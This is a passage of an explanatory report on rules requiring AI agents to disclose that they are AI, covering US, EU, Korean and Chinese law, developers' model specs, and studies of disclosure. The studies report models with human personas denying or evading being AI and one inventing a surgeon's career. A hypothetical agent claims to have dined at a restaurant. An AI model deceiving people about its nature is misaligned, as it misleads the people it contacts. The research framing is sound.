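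The California and New Jersey laws have another gap. Both define a bot as an automated online account where all or substantially all of the activity comes from something other than a person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* (2026) quotes this definition for California. An agent with its own account clearly fits the definition. But if Maria writes most of the emails in her mailbox and her agent sends one in ten, her account isn't a bot under either law, even though emails from her own mailbox are the ones recipients are most likely to think she wrote.

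Where these laws do apply, the person using the bot is responsible for disclosure. In New Jersey, Maria could owe $2,500 because her agent didn't say it was an AI, even if she didn't know it would leave this out. The EU puts the duty on the provider, which seems fairer for consumer products, since Maria can't see how a company has programmed her agent to open a conversation. The law firm's advice to err on the side of transparency is aimed at advertisers, who have lawyers to guide them.

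Utah's law covers the fewest private users. Its general duty applies to a "supplier", defined in the text reproduced by Justia (2025) as a seller, lessor, broker or other person who regularly solicits, engages in or enforces consumer transactions. A self-employed cleaner whose agent answers enquiries probably counts as a supplier, but Maria almost certainly doesn't, because she is a customer.

The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a supplier's AI to disclose that it is an AI only if the other person makes a "clear and unambiguous request". Few customers are likely to ask, since even the judges in Turing tests rarely did. But suppliers have a reason to disclose earlier, because the state can't take action against them for breaking the disclosure rules if the AI says at the outset and throughout the interaction that it is an AI.

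In Utah, licensed professionals have a stricter duty when they use generative AI to collect sensitive information, such as health or financial data, or to give advice that people may rely on for important decisions. They must disclose the AI use aloud at the start of a spoken conversation, or in writing before a written one. Utah also bars businesses from answering consumer protection claims by arguing that the AI made the false statement.

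Several states have separate laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. According to Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, these laws protect the chatbot's users, not third parties it contacts, and some let users sue.

### Two general duties that didn't survive

Colorado nearly had a rule much like the EU's. According to Counsel Stack's *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 6-1-1704* (2026), the state's 2024 AI Act would have required anyone who offered an AI system "intended to interact with consumers" to make sure each consumer knew they were interacting with an AI. The Act defined a consumer as an individual who lives in Colorado, so the duty could have protected a restaurant host in Denver from an undisclosed booking agent. It would have applied to the company behind the agent.

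The Colorado AI Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but businesses called it too burdensome and the AI company xAI challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law requires notice only when an automated system materially influences an important decision about someone. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) expressly excludes routine scheduling and the sorting of customer service requests. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court suspends it, and businesses will normally get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act.

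A second Colorado law, also due to take effect in January 2027, requires companies that offer conversational AI to the public to tell users that they are interacting with an AI. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), is mostly about protecting children who use chatbots. A host who answers a call from someone else's agent isn't a user in the ordinary sense.

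In 2025, California considered an even broader duty in AB 410, which would have required every bot to disclose that it was a bot before any interaction, answer truthfully when asked, and not mislead people about what it was. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) explains that the duty would have applied whatever the bot's purpose, so it would have covered a request for career advice as well as a sales pitch. The committee proposed moving the duty from the bot to the person using it. That makes legal sense because a bot can't pay a fine, but it would again have left Maria responsible for her agent's disclosure.

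The bill kept the idea of an "online account", so it probably wouldn't have covered phone calls. Another committee held it back in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *AB 410* (2025), and it went no further that year.

### California's right to reach a human

In September 2026 California instead adopted a narrower law, AB 1609, about companies' own chatbots. It covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide. These businesses may not present a customer service chatbot as a human, and they must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. The disclosure must be in the same medium as the conversation, so a notice on a website wouldn't be enough for a phone bot.

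According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), most of the law is about giving customers access to a human agent. A customer must be able to ask for one during business hours. The business must then make a good faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep her from waiting more than 15 minutes at a time, or an hour in total.

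The law doesn't cover business-only lines, credit reporting agencies or hospitals' communications about care. It refers to 1 January 2027 as a cut-off for existing services, and most California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them.

Labour unions supported the bill, and banking and technology groups opposed it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that chatbots "have become increasingly prevalent, and everybody hates them". It cited a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. The survey came from a company founder's article, so it's weak evidence of how customers in general feel, but it suggests why legislators gave customers a way out of talking to AI as well as a notice that they were doing so.

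In a refund dispute, AB 1609 would require a large airline's bot to disclose that it is an AI, but would not require the same of Maria's agent. It might also let her agent ask for a human, because it gives that right to "customers" without specifying whether a customer's software can ask on her behalf. If agents can ask, the airline would have to try to put a person on the line within 15 minutes, and that person might spend the next half hour talking to a machine without knowing it. Airlines would have good reason to object, and the attorney general may need to clarify this.

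### The federal ban on deceptive business practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive acts in commerce. According to DLA Piper, the ban often requires a company to disclose that it is using a chatbot, but only if people wouldn't expect one and knowing would likely affect their choices about a product. State consumer laws apply a similar test.

This test is about what the recipient would have done, so it fits the earlier question of whether a host would have hung up if she had known the caller was an AI. But it is a poor fit for the host because she is selling a table rather than choosing a product, and Maria isn't running a business. The ban applies much better to a company whose bot sells something to Maria.

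The FTC could instead pursue the agent's provider for giving users a tool to deceive others. It made this argument in 2024 against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. But the FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, so it seems unlikely to use the same argument against a booking agent soon. Recipients can't sue under the federal ban themselves, though they sometimes can under state consumer laws.

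### Artificial voices on the phone

For phone calls, the most important law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls using "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Congress had recorded sales messages in mind. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices count as artificial, weeks after someone used a fake of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters not to vote in a primary.

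Two duties follow for a caller that uses an AI voice. The first is to get consent, and whether it applies depends on the line:

- **Mobile phones:** the caller needs the recipient's prior consent, except in an emergency.
- **Home landlines:** the caller generally needs consent, but the FCC exempts calls without advertising, up to three in 30 days.
- **Ordinary business landlines:** the caller doesn't need consent.
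- **Lines where the recipient pays for the call:** the caller needs consent, and this appears to include freephone numbers.

Second, the FCC's rules require an artificial-voice message to begin by identifying the "business, individual, or other entity" responsible for initiating the call. The caller must also give a phone number during or after the message. This rule has no exception for business landlines.

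US federal phone law requires an AI booking agent to say who is responsible for the call but not that it is an AI, which is almost the reverse of what Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires.

The law doesn't settle whether Maria or the provider is responsible for the call. In 2015 the FCC said this depends on who took the steps needed to place the call, and on whether anyone else was involved enough to count as having initiated it. When a user only asks for quotes and Google decides which garages to ring, Google looks like the caller. When Maria gives her agent a restaurant's number and approves the plan for the call, as CALL-E's users do, she looks much more like the caller. An agent could cover both possibilities by saying, "This is an automated call from [service name] for Maria Jensen."

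People called without the required consent can sue for $500 per call, and a court can triple that if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. If Maria's agent calls three plumbers on their mobiles without consent, they could claim a total of $1,500, or up to $4,500 with tripled damages. A provider that places a million such calls could face claims starting at $500 million. This gives companies a strong reason to be careful about which numbers their agents call, but no reason to disclose that the caller is an AI.

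Courts may also disagree with the FCC. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that the agency's reading of this Act doesn't bind federal trial courts. A judge could therefore decide that Congress didn't mean "artificial voice" to include an AI that holds a conversation. The FCC's reading seems closer to the statute's wording, because a synthetic voice is artificial whether or not it can answer questions.

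States also have their own telephone laws. California has a rule for automatic dialling devices that play recorded messages, according to the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A live, natural voice must first introduce the call, ask whether the person is willing to hear the recording, and say if the recording uses an artificial voice. The rule may not cover an AI agent that makes up its sentences during the call, since it isn't playing a recording. If the rule does apply, a human would have to introduce every call, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Laws like this may be why Google leaves five states out of its calling service.

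### What became of the proposed phone rules

The FCC's August 2024 proposal would have filled the gap in federal phone law by requiring a notice at the start of each AI-voice call. It would also have required businesses to say, when asking people to consent to artificial-voice calls, that these included AI-generated calls.

The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal. DLA Piper's January 2026 survey lists the FTC's ban as the federal standard and includes no such phone rule, although the survey mainly covers chatbots.

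The Club for Growth's petition on political calls was still pending in October. Granting it wouldn't help Maria book a table, because her call isn't political, but it could make booking harder if a season of campaign calls leads people to hang up on artificial voices.

Two US senators also proposed a disclosure rule for call centres in 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A call centre's agent would have to say immediately where it is and whether it is an AI, and the customer could then ask for a transfer to a call centre in the United States. The proposal hasn't become law, and it too would protect customers from companies' bots.

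### The booking call, the cold email and the refund dispute in America

The table shows how the federal rules and the state bot laws apply to a private user's agent, assuming that courts accept the FCC's view of AI voices.

| Contact | Does the agent need consent first? | Must it say who is responsible? | Must it say that it is an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking call to a restaurant's landline | No | Yes | No |
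| Booking call to a tradesman's mobile | Yes, but he may have given it by advertising the number | Yes | No |
| Cold email asking for career advice | No | No | No |
| Refund dispute by web chat | No | No | Possibly in New Jersey, if it is about goods |
| Refund dispute by phone | Possibly, if the company pays for the call | Yes | No |

The most important doubt is whether a tradesman has consented to the call. In 1992 the FCC said that people who knowingly release their phone number have in effect given permission to call it, unless they say otherwise. A plumber who paints his mobile number on his van wants calls about leaks, so there is a good argument that he has consented to one from an AI agent. He hasn't agreed to calls from someone selling advertising. A court could still find that he invited calls only from people, since van owners in the 1990s were unlikely to be thinking of AI.

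If he tells Maria's agent not to call again, a second call to his mobile would be very hard to defend. But his refusal wouldn't clearly bind other users of the same service, unless the service itself counts as the caller.

An agent often can't tell from a phone number whether the rules for landlines or mobiles apply. Americans can move a landline number to a mobile, and many small restaurants use a mobile as their only phone. A provider can check numbers against databases that list these transfers, but a user who builds her own agent probably won't think to do this. The cautious course is to treat every number as a mobile and call only numbers that a business has published for enquiries.

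The cold email is subject to the fewest rules. The federal CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 covers email whose main purpose is to advertise or promote something, so it doesn't apply to Maria's request for advice. If she were a freelance designer pitching for work, her agent would have to include accurate sender information, a postal address and a way to opt out, but it still wouldn't have to mention AI. The state bot laws don't require the agent to tell the engineer that it is AI either. California's and New Jersey's apply only when a sale or an election is involved, and Maine's applies only to trade with a consumer.

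Most of the state laws don't apply to Maria's side of the refund dispute by web chat because they govern only the company's side. California's 2019 law applies to anyone who uses a bot to bring about "a purchase or sale", but a refund is neither. If Maria's agent poses as her and falsely says that the kettle arrived broken, the false claim may be fraud whoever makes it, and it would get her into much more trouble than failing to disclose the AI.

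If Maria used an agent to sell her old sofa on a marketplace website, and it answered buyers from an account she never touched, New Jersey's law would apply to her in full. Maine's might also apply, if selling one sofa counts as trade. California's would apply if the agent hid that it was an AI in order to deceive buyers about the sofa's condition. It is odd that Maria must disclose her agent when she sells a sofa for $50 but not when she asks an engineer for an hour of his time.

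### Federal attempts to override state laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing their AI rules for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

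An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the bot laws remain in force unless Congress acts or a court strikes them down. They also seem unlikely targets, because the order is mainly directed at laws that burden AI developers or make models change their output, whereas most bot laws only require a bot's user to make a one-sentence disclosure. A federal standard for models might not cover what agents say when they first contact someone. For example, a rule that companies report how they tested their models wouldn't help a restaurant host know who is calling.

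The pressure has nevertheless had some effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* lists the order among the factors that complicated Colorado's replacement of its AI Act. By July 2026 the FTC had made clear that it did not think even the replacement narrowed the law enough, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). States have also narrowed their rules without being forced to, as Utah did with its disclosure rules in 2025.

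DLA Piper expects that the general ban on deception would survive if Congress overrode the state laws. The ban would still give customers some protection from companies' undisclosed bots. People contacted by private users' agents would lose very little, because the state laws barely protect them now.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI to tell users in advance that a product or service uses it. They must also label its output and give clear notice of artificial sound, images or video that people could easily mistake for the real thing. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, but the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

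The Act defines a user as someone to whom a business provides an AI product or service. When an AI agent phones a restaurant in Seoul, the user is the customer who sent it, who already knows it is an AI. The Act has a separate term for people whose life, safety or basic rights an AI significantly affects, but a restaurant booking hardly affects the host in that way. The rule on realistic voices is also written in terms of what users can recognise, though it might protect the host if regulators read it broadly.

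China's rules better address people who didn't choose the service. Its 2023 provisions on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered content, require providers to add a prominent label where the public might be confused or misled. The provisions specifically list conversation and writing that simulate a real person, and synthetic human voices. The label must alert the public, so a provider must add it even if its own customer already knows that AI was used.

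More detailed labelling rules followed in September 2025. Providers must add a visible notice to text, and a spoken notice or sound signal to audio at the beginning, end or another suitable point. A notice at the end would come too late for a host who has already taken the booking. Providers can also omit the visible label if the user asks them to and accepts responsibility for labelling, but they must keep a record for at least six months. Maria could therefore get an unlabelled draft of her email, but she would have to label it if she published it online.

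These rules cover internet information services, so it's less clear whether they apply to a live call over the ordinary telephone network. If they do, the agent might not have to say that it is an AI, because the national standard accepts a pattern of beeps (short-long, then short-short) that is Morse code for "AI". A plumber who heard the beeps would probably mistake them for a fault on the line. The European Commission wouldn't accept a tone by itself.

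## What do developers tell their agents to do, and do the agents obey?

A law can require an agent to disclose that it is an AI, but whether a restaurant host, for example, hears that disclosure depends on software that several parties shape. One company trains the underlying model, a business builds a product on it and writes instructions for it, and users add their own instructions. The product may also play or print a fixed notice regardless of what the model does.

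### Where the behaviour can be set

| Where | Who controls it | Example | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's developer | The model learns to admit that it is an AI when someone asks | Contrary instructions, and retraining if anyone can download the model |
| The business's instructions | The company that builds the product | "You are Anna, who books tables" | The developer's rules, if the model follows them |
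| The user's instructions | The user | "Don't mention that you're an AI" | The business's instructions or the developer's rules |
| A fixed notice | The business | A sentence at the start of every call | The business, by removing it |
| A filter on the model's answers | The developer or the business | Software that catches "No, I'm human" and replaces it | Whoever runs the filter, or wording that slips past it |

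A fixed notice is the most reliable way to get upfront disclosure because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. But it covers only the start of the call. If the host passes the phone to her manager and he asks who is calling, the model has to answer. A mail tool could similarly add a line to every email, though an agent that uses webmail in a browser would bypass it.

### OpenAI's order of command

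OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a document the company publishes, as its "formal framework for model behavior". On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, which its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces. Two of them, honesty and care, are relevant to the people an agent contacts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about what the model does, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms. A booking call affects the restaurant host who answers it, so both values could protect her even if she is not OpenAI's customer.

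When instructions conflict under OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI's boundaries come first, then those of the business that built the product, then the user's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this order essentially unchanged from the previous version. Only OpenAI can write "root-level" rules, and nobody else can override them. A user can explicitly override a "user-level" principle, and even an implied wish can override the weakest rules, called guidelines.

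Suppose a booking service runs on an OpenAI model and instructs it to open each call by saying that it is an AI. Maria Jensen, a user, tells it to skip the disclosure. The business's instructions take priority over hers, so the model should disclose anyway. If the business had given no instruction, the model would follow her order unless OpenAI had a disclosure rule that users can't override. If she builds the agent herself on OpenAI's model, she also writes the instructions that the business would have written, so only OpenAI's rules could prevent her from skipping the disclosure.

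The recipient has no authority in this order. Under the version that OpenAI (2025) published the previous October, a model treats instructions in quoted text or tool outputs as information, with no authority by default. This rule is meant to stop a web page or an email from hijacking the agent, but it also means that an engineer who writes back "If you're an AI, say so" can't order Maria's agent to do anything. The agent can still answer him truthfully, but it would do so because of its honesty rules.

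This may work differently on the phone, where a calling product might feed the host's words to the model as user messages. The model would then treat her as its user. Whether a recipient benefits from rules written for users may therefore depend on a technical choice that neither the recipient nor Maria can see.

Other parts of the Spec would close some loopholes:

- **Legal duties:** the 2025 version told models to operate within applicable law, and Mowshowitz reports that the new one puts more emphasis on this at root level. An agent that calls a restaurant in Rome should therefore disclose under EU law even if Maria objects, provided it works out that EU law applies.
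- **Pretended rehearsals:** a new root-level rule tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if someone describes the task as a simulation. Maria could get around this only with an explicit instruction to the contrary, so telling the agent that the host is an actor shouldn't be enough.
- **Delegation:** a model shouldn't get around a prohibition by having someone else do the forbidden thing. If it may not pose as a human, it may not have a second agent pose as one either.

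OpenAI's usage policies work differently because they bind customers, not the model. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, a business may give its AI a name and personality but may not have it deny being an AI when someone sincerely asks. On this reading, "Anna" doesn't have to say what she is until the host asks. A business that breaks the policy could lose access to the model, but the host would still hear the denial until OpenAI notices. ConductAtlas also describes the provision as protecting users, so it may not cover the host, who isn't a user of the product Maria chose.

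Models do not always follow the rules their developers publish. OpenAI writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that in its own tests of compliance with the whole Spec, GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These figures cover everything from tone to safety, so they don't show how often a model admits to being an AI.

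### Anthropic and Google

The AI Agent Index records that Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to pass Claude off as a human. Like OpenAI's policy, it binds the business using the model. Anthropic also publishes a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz regards OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of rules for action and says the constitution puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

A specific rule, such as "never deny being an AI", is easier to test than general honesty, because a tester can ask the question a thousand times and count the denials. But a rule written for chatbot users may not mention the other people an agent contacts, such as restaurant hosts. A model that had learned to be honest in general would be honest with a host even without such a rule. Experiments are needed to find out whether training achieves this.

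Google handles disclosure through the product that makes its calls to businesses. It promises that these calls will open with a statement that an automated system from Google is calling on behalf of a user. This is the clearest of the three commitments to the person who answers the phone. However, it covers only Google's own calling service, and an agent that another company builds on a Google model won't open with this statement unless that company adds a similar line.

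### The case for disclosure on request

In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Southampton, propose that an AI should always say that it is an AI when someone directly asks. The answer would have to be explicit, so an evasive reply such as "That's an interesting question!" wouldn't count. The behaviour would also have to be part of the model, either through training or through a filter so closely tied to the model that a business can't simply remove it.

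They compare truthful answers with on-screen labels and with watermarks and similar tools. Labels are inexpensive, but a business can leave them out, people stop noticing them, and a phone call has no screen. Watermarks and similar tools can show afterwards that an AI produced a recording, but detecting a synthetic voice during a live call remains an open problem. A truthful answer needs no screen or special software, and the person who asks gets it immediately.

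Gausen and colleagues chose disclosure on request over upfront disclosure mainly because of role-play. Millions of people chat with AI characters for fun, and constant reminders would spoil the story. Under their proposal, a user can stay in the story until she asks the model whether it is an AI. The model may keep saying it is a starship captain or a girlfriend, because those are roles, but it may not say it is human.

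This is a good reason for a companion app but a poor one for a booking call, since the host hasn't chosen a story that disclosure could spoil. The proposal's exceptions also suit her badly. Gausen and colleagues don't require disclosure when a question merely implies that the AI has had human experiences, such as "What was your childhood like?" The host might ask, "Have you eaten with us before?" If the agent replied, "Yes, last spring, the fish was lovely," it would strengthen her belief that she was talking to a diner, even though she never asked whether it was human. A rule meant to protect recipients would have to cover that answer too.

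They also considered a standard phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any AI disclose that it is not human. They rejected it because people would have to know the phrase, small variations of it might not work, developers outside the English-speaking world might not adopt it, and anyone who wanted to conceal an AI would know which words to train it to ignore.

### What six models did when asked

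Gausen and colleagues then tested whether existing models already behave this way. They wrote 20 versions of the question, from "Are you a human?" to "Is this a conversation with an automated system?", and combined each with 35 different instructions to the model. They ran each combination ten times, which gave 7,000 text answers per model. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the models tested, classified the answers, and its classifications matched those of two of the researchers on 99% of a sample of 200.

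The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3, DeepSeek's V3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3 Next and Hume's EVI, a voice system that also accepts text. None came from Anthropic or Google. By the time the study appeared in March 2026, OpenAI had superseded GPT-4o with several newer models, and Meta had superseded Llama 3.3.

| What the instructions told the model | Example | Answers in text that disclosed |
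|---|---|---|
| To be an assistant | "You are a helpful assistant." | Almost 100% for most models, clearly fewer for EVI |
| To be a particular person | "You are Marcus, a 45-year-old male." | Under 50% for most models |
| To be that person and stay in character | "Do not break from character under any circumstance." | Fewer still |
| To be that person and hide the AI | "Do not say you are AI under any circumstance." | Under 1.5% for every model |

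The last row fits with the romance-scam study, where three older models with similar instructions never disclosed either. Gausen and colleagues also counted evasive answers as failures, so not all of the remaining 98.5% were lies. One model replied that it didn't really "identify" as anything. That answer is not much better than a denial for a host who wants to know whether the caller is human.

A model given a human role doesn't reliably disclose that it is an AI, even if nobody tells it to hide anything. A business might name its agent Marcus just to make it sound friendly. Longer descriptions of the person's character and way of speaking lowered disclosure further, most of all when the instructions didn't tell the model how to handle questions.

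Part of the fall may be reasonable behaviour. A model told to be a 45-year-old man could take "Are you a human?" as part of a game. That might be right in a companion app but would be wrong on a phone call to a restaurant, and the instruction "You are Marcus" looks the same in both cases. An agent needs some other sign that the person asking isn't playing, such as an instruction that the call goes to a real business.

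The results for voice are less clear. Gausen and colleagues put spoken questions to only two models, GPT-4o and EVI, using six synthetic voices. GPT-4o disclosed more often when it heard the question than when it read it, while EVI did so more often in some cases and less often in others. Developers therefore can't assume that a model tested in text will behave the same on the phone.

To increase disclosure, the researchers also put "Always disclose you are AI when asked" before these two models' other instructions. GPT-4o then disclosed more often in voice with every kind of instruction, but in text only when the instructions gave it no human role. EVI disclosed more often in text but hardly changed in voice. When the instructions also told the models to hide that they were AI, they disclosed less than 25% of the time, and often never.

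These results weaken one of the paper's own arguments. Gausen and colleagues write that a business can't remove disclosure that is built into the model, and that anyone who wants to conceal an AI would need extra technical effort. In the models they tested, a one-sentence instruction was enough. They acknowledge that their argument describes what a better-trained model could offer.

The methods suggested for making models truthful about being an AI already exist for other safety rules. Developers could reward truthful answers about identity during training, or add the rule to the principles that a model uses to criticise its own drafts. They could also train the model on instructions designed to make it hide that it is an AI, so that it learns to accept a new name or tone from a business but not an order to say it is human. A filter could catch false answers afterwards and is quicker to update,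 though unusual wording might get past it. Models already refuse some requests whatever a business tells them, so it should be feasible to train them to always answer this question truthfully, at least if only their developers can modify them.

### Models in professional roles

A recipient may never ask whether they are dealing with an AI. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested whether models disclose that they are AI without being asked directly. He gave 16 downloadable models a professional role and asked four questions about their expertise, starting with how they had acquired their knowledge. An honest answer would mention training on data.

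The models disclosed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of answers when they had no role or the role of an AI assistant, and in 36.2% when they had a professional role. The rate was 60.1% for a financial adviser, 34.3% for a small business owner, 26.5% for a classical musician and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. For the neurosurgeon, the rate in the first answer was 3.8%. One model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

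Diep counted an answer as disclosing even if it mentioned being an AI and then carried on in the role, which raises the models' disclosure rates. He also used only one description of each profession. The neurosurgeon had 25 years of experience and a great reputation, while the adviser had helped hundreds of clients, so the difference in their disclosure rates may come from the wording rather than the profession.

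Average disclosure rates in professional roles ranged from 2.8% to 74.2% between models, and model size explained very little of the difference. A business that wants an honest agent therefore can't rely on choosing a larger model, and has to test the particular model with the instructions it plans to give. The models in this study, from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, are now at least a year old.

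Diep then changed the neurosurgeon's instructions and asked the same questions again.

| Change to the instructions | Answers that disclosed |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
| Added "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

Telling the models to be honest in general barely increased disclosure, though one might expect them to see an invented surgical career as dishonest. The specific instruction nearly tripled disclosure, but a third of answers still lacked it, and the effect ranged from a fall of 8 points in one model to a rise of 89.5 points in another. Broad values in documents like the Model Spec may therefore not be enough, because a model told to be honest in general may not apply that to what it says about itself.

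Diep's instruction worked well when nothing in the role told the model to conceal that it was an AI. In Gausen and colleagues' tests, a similar instruction failed when the model was also explicitly told to hide this. An instruction to be honest is therefore worth adding for a business that gave its agent a persona without thinking about disclosure, but it does little to protect recipients from a business or user who wants to deceive them.

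### From a chat window to a real task

Both studies tested models in conversation, without email, a phone or a task to complete. An agent that phones a restaurant has a goal, and admitting that it is an AI might end the call. A model that admits this when nothing depends on the answer could be less forthcoming once it has learned that hosts hang up. It could also be more forthcoming, since a real task gives it better reason to think that the person asking is sincere.

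The tested roles, such as neurosurgeon, also differed from those an agent for a private user would have. If Maria's agent is told "You are an AI agent that makes calls for Maria Jensen", the results for neutral instructions are the better guide, and the agent will probably answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. Some voice systems in the listening tests volunteered that they were AI.

"Reply to my emails as me" is more worrying because it gives the agent a human role, with a real name, a job and years of old messages to imitate. This resembles the long character descriptions that lowered disclosure further in Gausen and colleagues' tests. Maria may only want her emails to sound like her, and may not realise that this makes her agent less likely to answer honestly about what it is.

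The engineer's question would also reach the agent as output from its mail tool, whereas both studies presented the questions as user messages. It would be useful to give an agent a mailbox and a persona, have strangers ask it what it is, and then repeat the test with an agent that loses something by telling the truth.

### What a recipient gains from being able to ask

Disclosure on request has one clear advantage over a notice because it can still work when a business is careless. If a booking service forgets to add an opening line, a suspicious host can still find out by asking. She can also ask again later in the call, or after the phone has changed hands.

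Its main weakness is that few people ask. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't directly help someone who never thinks of the question, such as a parent who gets a ransom call from a criminal using a copy of their child's voice. Even judges in Turing tests asked outright in only 19% of games. If hosts asked that often and agents with a human role answered truthfully half the time, only 9.5% of hosts would learn the truth by asking (0.19 × 0.5). Perfectly honest agents would raise that figure only to 19%, so for most hosts, training agents to answer honestly can't replace disclosure at the start of the conversation.

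In a refund dispute, the company could begin every chat by asking "Are you the customer, or an AI acting for the customer?" so that its staff don't have to. If agents answered truthfully, this would work almost as well as upfront disclosure, and human customers would only have to click once. A restaurant host could also ask every caller whether they are human, but this would annoy some of them.

The recipient of a cold email has the least chance to ask whether an AI agent sent it. The engineer has to decide whether to spend time on Maria's message, and writing back to ask takes some of that time. A reply would also show the sender that someone reads the address, which he may not want if the message is one of two hundred.

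The person who answers his question may not have written the first email. If Maria and her agent share a mailbox, she might see the question herself and truthfully reply that she is a person. He would then believe that a person had also written the first email. "Did an AI write this?" is a better question than "Are you an AI?", but the proposed guarantee covers only what the AI is, not who wrote an earlier message. For him to get a reliable answer, the agent would have to keep a record of which emails it had sent, and Maria would have to be honest about them too.

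## How could a breach be found and proved?

Suppose an agent phones a restaurant in Lyon, books a table for Maria Jensen and never says that it is an AI. The host finds the caller slightly odd and tells her manager. Before an authority can act, someone has to show that an AI made the call, that it didn't disclose this, who sent the AI, and who had the duty to make it disclose.

### What the recipient has to go on

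The host's evidence is mostly her memory of a two-minute call. Her phone log shows the caller's number and the time, but small restaurants rarely record calls, and several US states forbid recording unless everyone on the line agrees. Even if she had asked whether the caller was human, a model with a human persona might have denied being an AI, and she would have no record of the denial.

The engineer who gets Maria's cold email can prove that it contained no AI disclosure, because he has the full text. But if it came from Maria's own mailbox, little in it shows whether she or her agent wrote it.

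Detection software estimates whether an AI produced the words or the sound, but the duty to disclose depends on whether the recipient was dealing with an AI. If Maria let an AI draft her email, then checked it and sent it herself, a perfect detector would flag the email although nobody had broken a rule. Even heavy editing might not prevent this, since edited drafts tend to keep much of the AI's style. On the phone, a perfect detector would also flag a stroke survivor who speaks through software.

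Short emails and phone calls give detectors of AI-generated text and speech little evidence. A three-line email asking for a refund reads much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a phone line removes some of the sound that might distinguish a synthetic voice. A detector's accuracy on long essays or studio recordings is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on these emails and calls.

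### How many people would a detector accuse?

Most callers are still people, so even a low rate of false alarms would mean many people are mistaken for AI. In Li and colleagues' tests, listeners failed to recognise at least 13% of the real English speakers as human.

Suppose a restaurant chain gets 10,000 calls in a month and AI agents make 500 of them. If its staff judge about as well as those listeners, they might catch 400 of the agent calls (80%), but they would also suspect 1,235 of the 9,500 human callers (13%). The table compares the staff with a detector that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. The detector's rates are invented.

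| Who or what judges the calls | Calls from AI agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged callers who are people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, by ear | 500 of 10,000 | 400 | 1,235 | 76% |
| Detector | 500 of 10,000 | 475 | 95 | 17% |
| Detector | 100 of 10,000 | 95 | 99 | 51% |

The same software gives much weaker evidence when AI callers are rare. If only 100 of the callers were AI agents, an accusation against any one caller would be about as likely to be wrong as right.

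Several flagged calls from the same number would be stronger evidence than one, but only if the detector's errors are independent. If the software mistakes a man with an unusual voice for an AI once, it will probably do so every time he calls. An authority could reasonably use a detector to choose which numbers to investigate, but a single flagged call shouldn't be enough to justify a fine, or hanging up.

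Websites can collect more evidence than a listener can, which matters for refund disputes by web chat. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and write forum posts on a website that recorded how they did it. Browser details such as screen size were of limited use because several agents shared the same kind of browser. The agents' behaviour was much more distinctive. Some pasted whole answers at once, repeatedly deleted and retyped text, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse towards it.

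A classifier trained on such features detected all seven agents. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, detected only one. But Wang and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on the same seven products, and they warn that future agents may behave more like people. Some people also paste whole answers as agents do, such as customers who dictate their messages or write them in another program first.

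### From the phone number to someone answerable

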